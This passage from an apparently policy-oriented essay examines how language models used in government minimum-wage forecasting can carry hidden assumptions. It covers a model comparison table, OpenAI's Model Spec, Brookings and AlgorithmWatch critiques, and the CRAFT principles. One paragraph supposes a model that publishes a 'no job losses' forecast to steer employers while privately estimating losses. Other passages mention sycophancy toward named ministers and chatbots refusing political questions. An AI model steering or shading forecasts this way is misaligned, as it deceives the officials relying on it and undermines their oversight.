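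| Model | Correct with 36 months of history, without → with theory | Correct with 60 months of history, without → with theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2% → 50.7% | 52.8% → 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.2% → 56.9% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% → 56.9% | 57.6% → 59.0% |

Park concludes that the theory helps some models in some conditions. Even that may overstate the evidence, because the largest gain was nine more correct months out of 144, which could be luck.

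The prompts also described feedback among investors but did not tell the model that its own forecast might affect the market. Park leaves testing that to future work. A model told about its own influence would have a harder task, because a correct forecast of job losses would require an estimate of how strongly employers react to the forecast, and hardly anyone has measured that. The model might also start choosing forecasts for their effects. If a forecast of no job losses would lead employers to cut fewer jobs, a model that aimed to protect jobs could publish it even if it had estimated that some jobs would be lost. Hardt and colleagues call the general practice steering, as opposed to learning, and an official who had asked for a forecast would have good reason to object.

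### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company wants more people to understand and help shape AI. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. This version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

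OpenAI's new rules keep objectivity as the default on contested questions, according to a Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user prefers. A model that followed this rule would not tell Esken's office and Merz's office that the evidence favoured opposite policies, as happened in AlgorithmWatch's test. The report adds that OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow the new rules.

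The rule may be hard to apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. A chatbot that remembers a minister's election promise should use it to understand the task but ignore it when weighing the evidence. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

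A chatbot that argued for a lower minimum wage would plainly break the objectivity rule, but one that forecast a 2% loss of jobs without mentioning employers' power over pay would look objective. The value of human agency is more relevant, since it means models should strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. But a chatbot could respect each user's freedom to choose and still give a million of them the same hidden assumption. To address that, a developer would have to look at answers across many users, for instance by measuring and publishing how often its model mentions each economic framework when people ask about wages.

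Developers test their own models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec, seven months before the current version of the Spec. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political bias for a lack of transparency, and notes that OpenAI gave little detail on how it wrote its 500 test questions. Brookings knew of no industry-wide benchmark.

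In Brookings' test of seven chatbots from late 2025, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes. Refusing is reasonable when a chatbot is asked to rate political parties, but it doesn't help a ministry that needs a forecast.

Politicians may also try to decide what counts as neutral. Brookings describes an American executive order that limits government purchases to models with "ideological neutrality" but treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. A government could do the same in economics by declaring that competitive labour markets are a fact and employers' power is ideology. An audit would not prevent this, because whoever runs it has to choose which studies to treat as true.

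Owners can apply pressure too. In July 2025, Elon Musk disliked an answer from his company's chatbot Grok about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and the next day a new version gave a different one. A New York Times analysis cited by Brookings found that between May and July, Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of a set of political questions, especially those about the government and the economy.

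A developer that trains its model to present rival economic frameworks has to choose which ones to include, and that choice could give it more influence than an unintended bias in the model would. Not choosing is no better, because the model will then favour the theory repeated most often in its training data. A reasonable compromise would be to include any framework that has support in published evidence and changes the forecast, publish the list, and let a ministry add to it. This rule would still favour some schools of economics, because journals publish work from some schools more readily than others.

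### What ministries can do

Governments do not have to wait for developers. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, set out five principles for policymakers, whose initials spell the name:

- Control: decide what the model is for, and keep the ability to do the work without it.
- Rigour: check its output against original sources and with experts.
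- Accountability: make a named person answerable for each decision it contributes to.
- Fairness: look for groups and perspectives it has left out, and find them elsewhere.
- Transparency: disclose its use, in more detail as its role moves from wording to substance.

Of the principles, fairness is the most useful against a hidden assumption. Checking sources would expose an invented study, but the studies behind the 2% forecast may all be real. Disclosure in proportion to the model's role is sensible but can miss small changes in wording that alter the meaning. For example, an official might ask a chatbot only to shorten a paragraph, and "could reduce employment in some towns" might come back as "will reduce employment".

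AlgorithmWatch similarly complains that government guidance often tells officials to review AI output without explaining how to find a bias that survives fact-checking. It is drafting three principles: officials should treat each output as a first draft that contains someone else's choices, they should show how they challenged or accepted those choices, and their organisation should record and discuss its experience with AI.

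A useful record for the minimum wage briefing would contain the question, the model version, the answer and the official's reason for keeping the 2% figure. It should stay attached to that figure when a colleague reuses the spreadsheet. Keeping such records takes time, and AlgorithmWatch itself asks whether they would change anyone's behaviour or just create paperwork. Officials might also move their more awkward questions to private accounts, where nobody keeps a record.

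The records are most useful when someone compares them, because an official who reviews a single briefing cannot see that ten other teams have used the same figure. A ministry could have an analyst collect all its wage briefings every few months and trace each forecast to its source. Eleven briefings that cite 2% amount to only one estimate if every team got the figure from a chatbot.

Guidance can also lead officials to use language models in similar ways. AlgorithmWatch found that some guides supply sample prompts or advise officials to mention which minister a briefing is for. Naming the minister invites sycophancy, while a shared prompt could lead every team to the same unstated assumption. Other guides, including the German government's, recommend trying several prompts for each task. This will help only if the prompts differ in substance, so one should ask what would happen if employers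 had the power to set wages.
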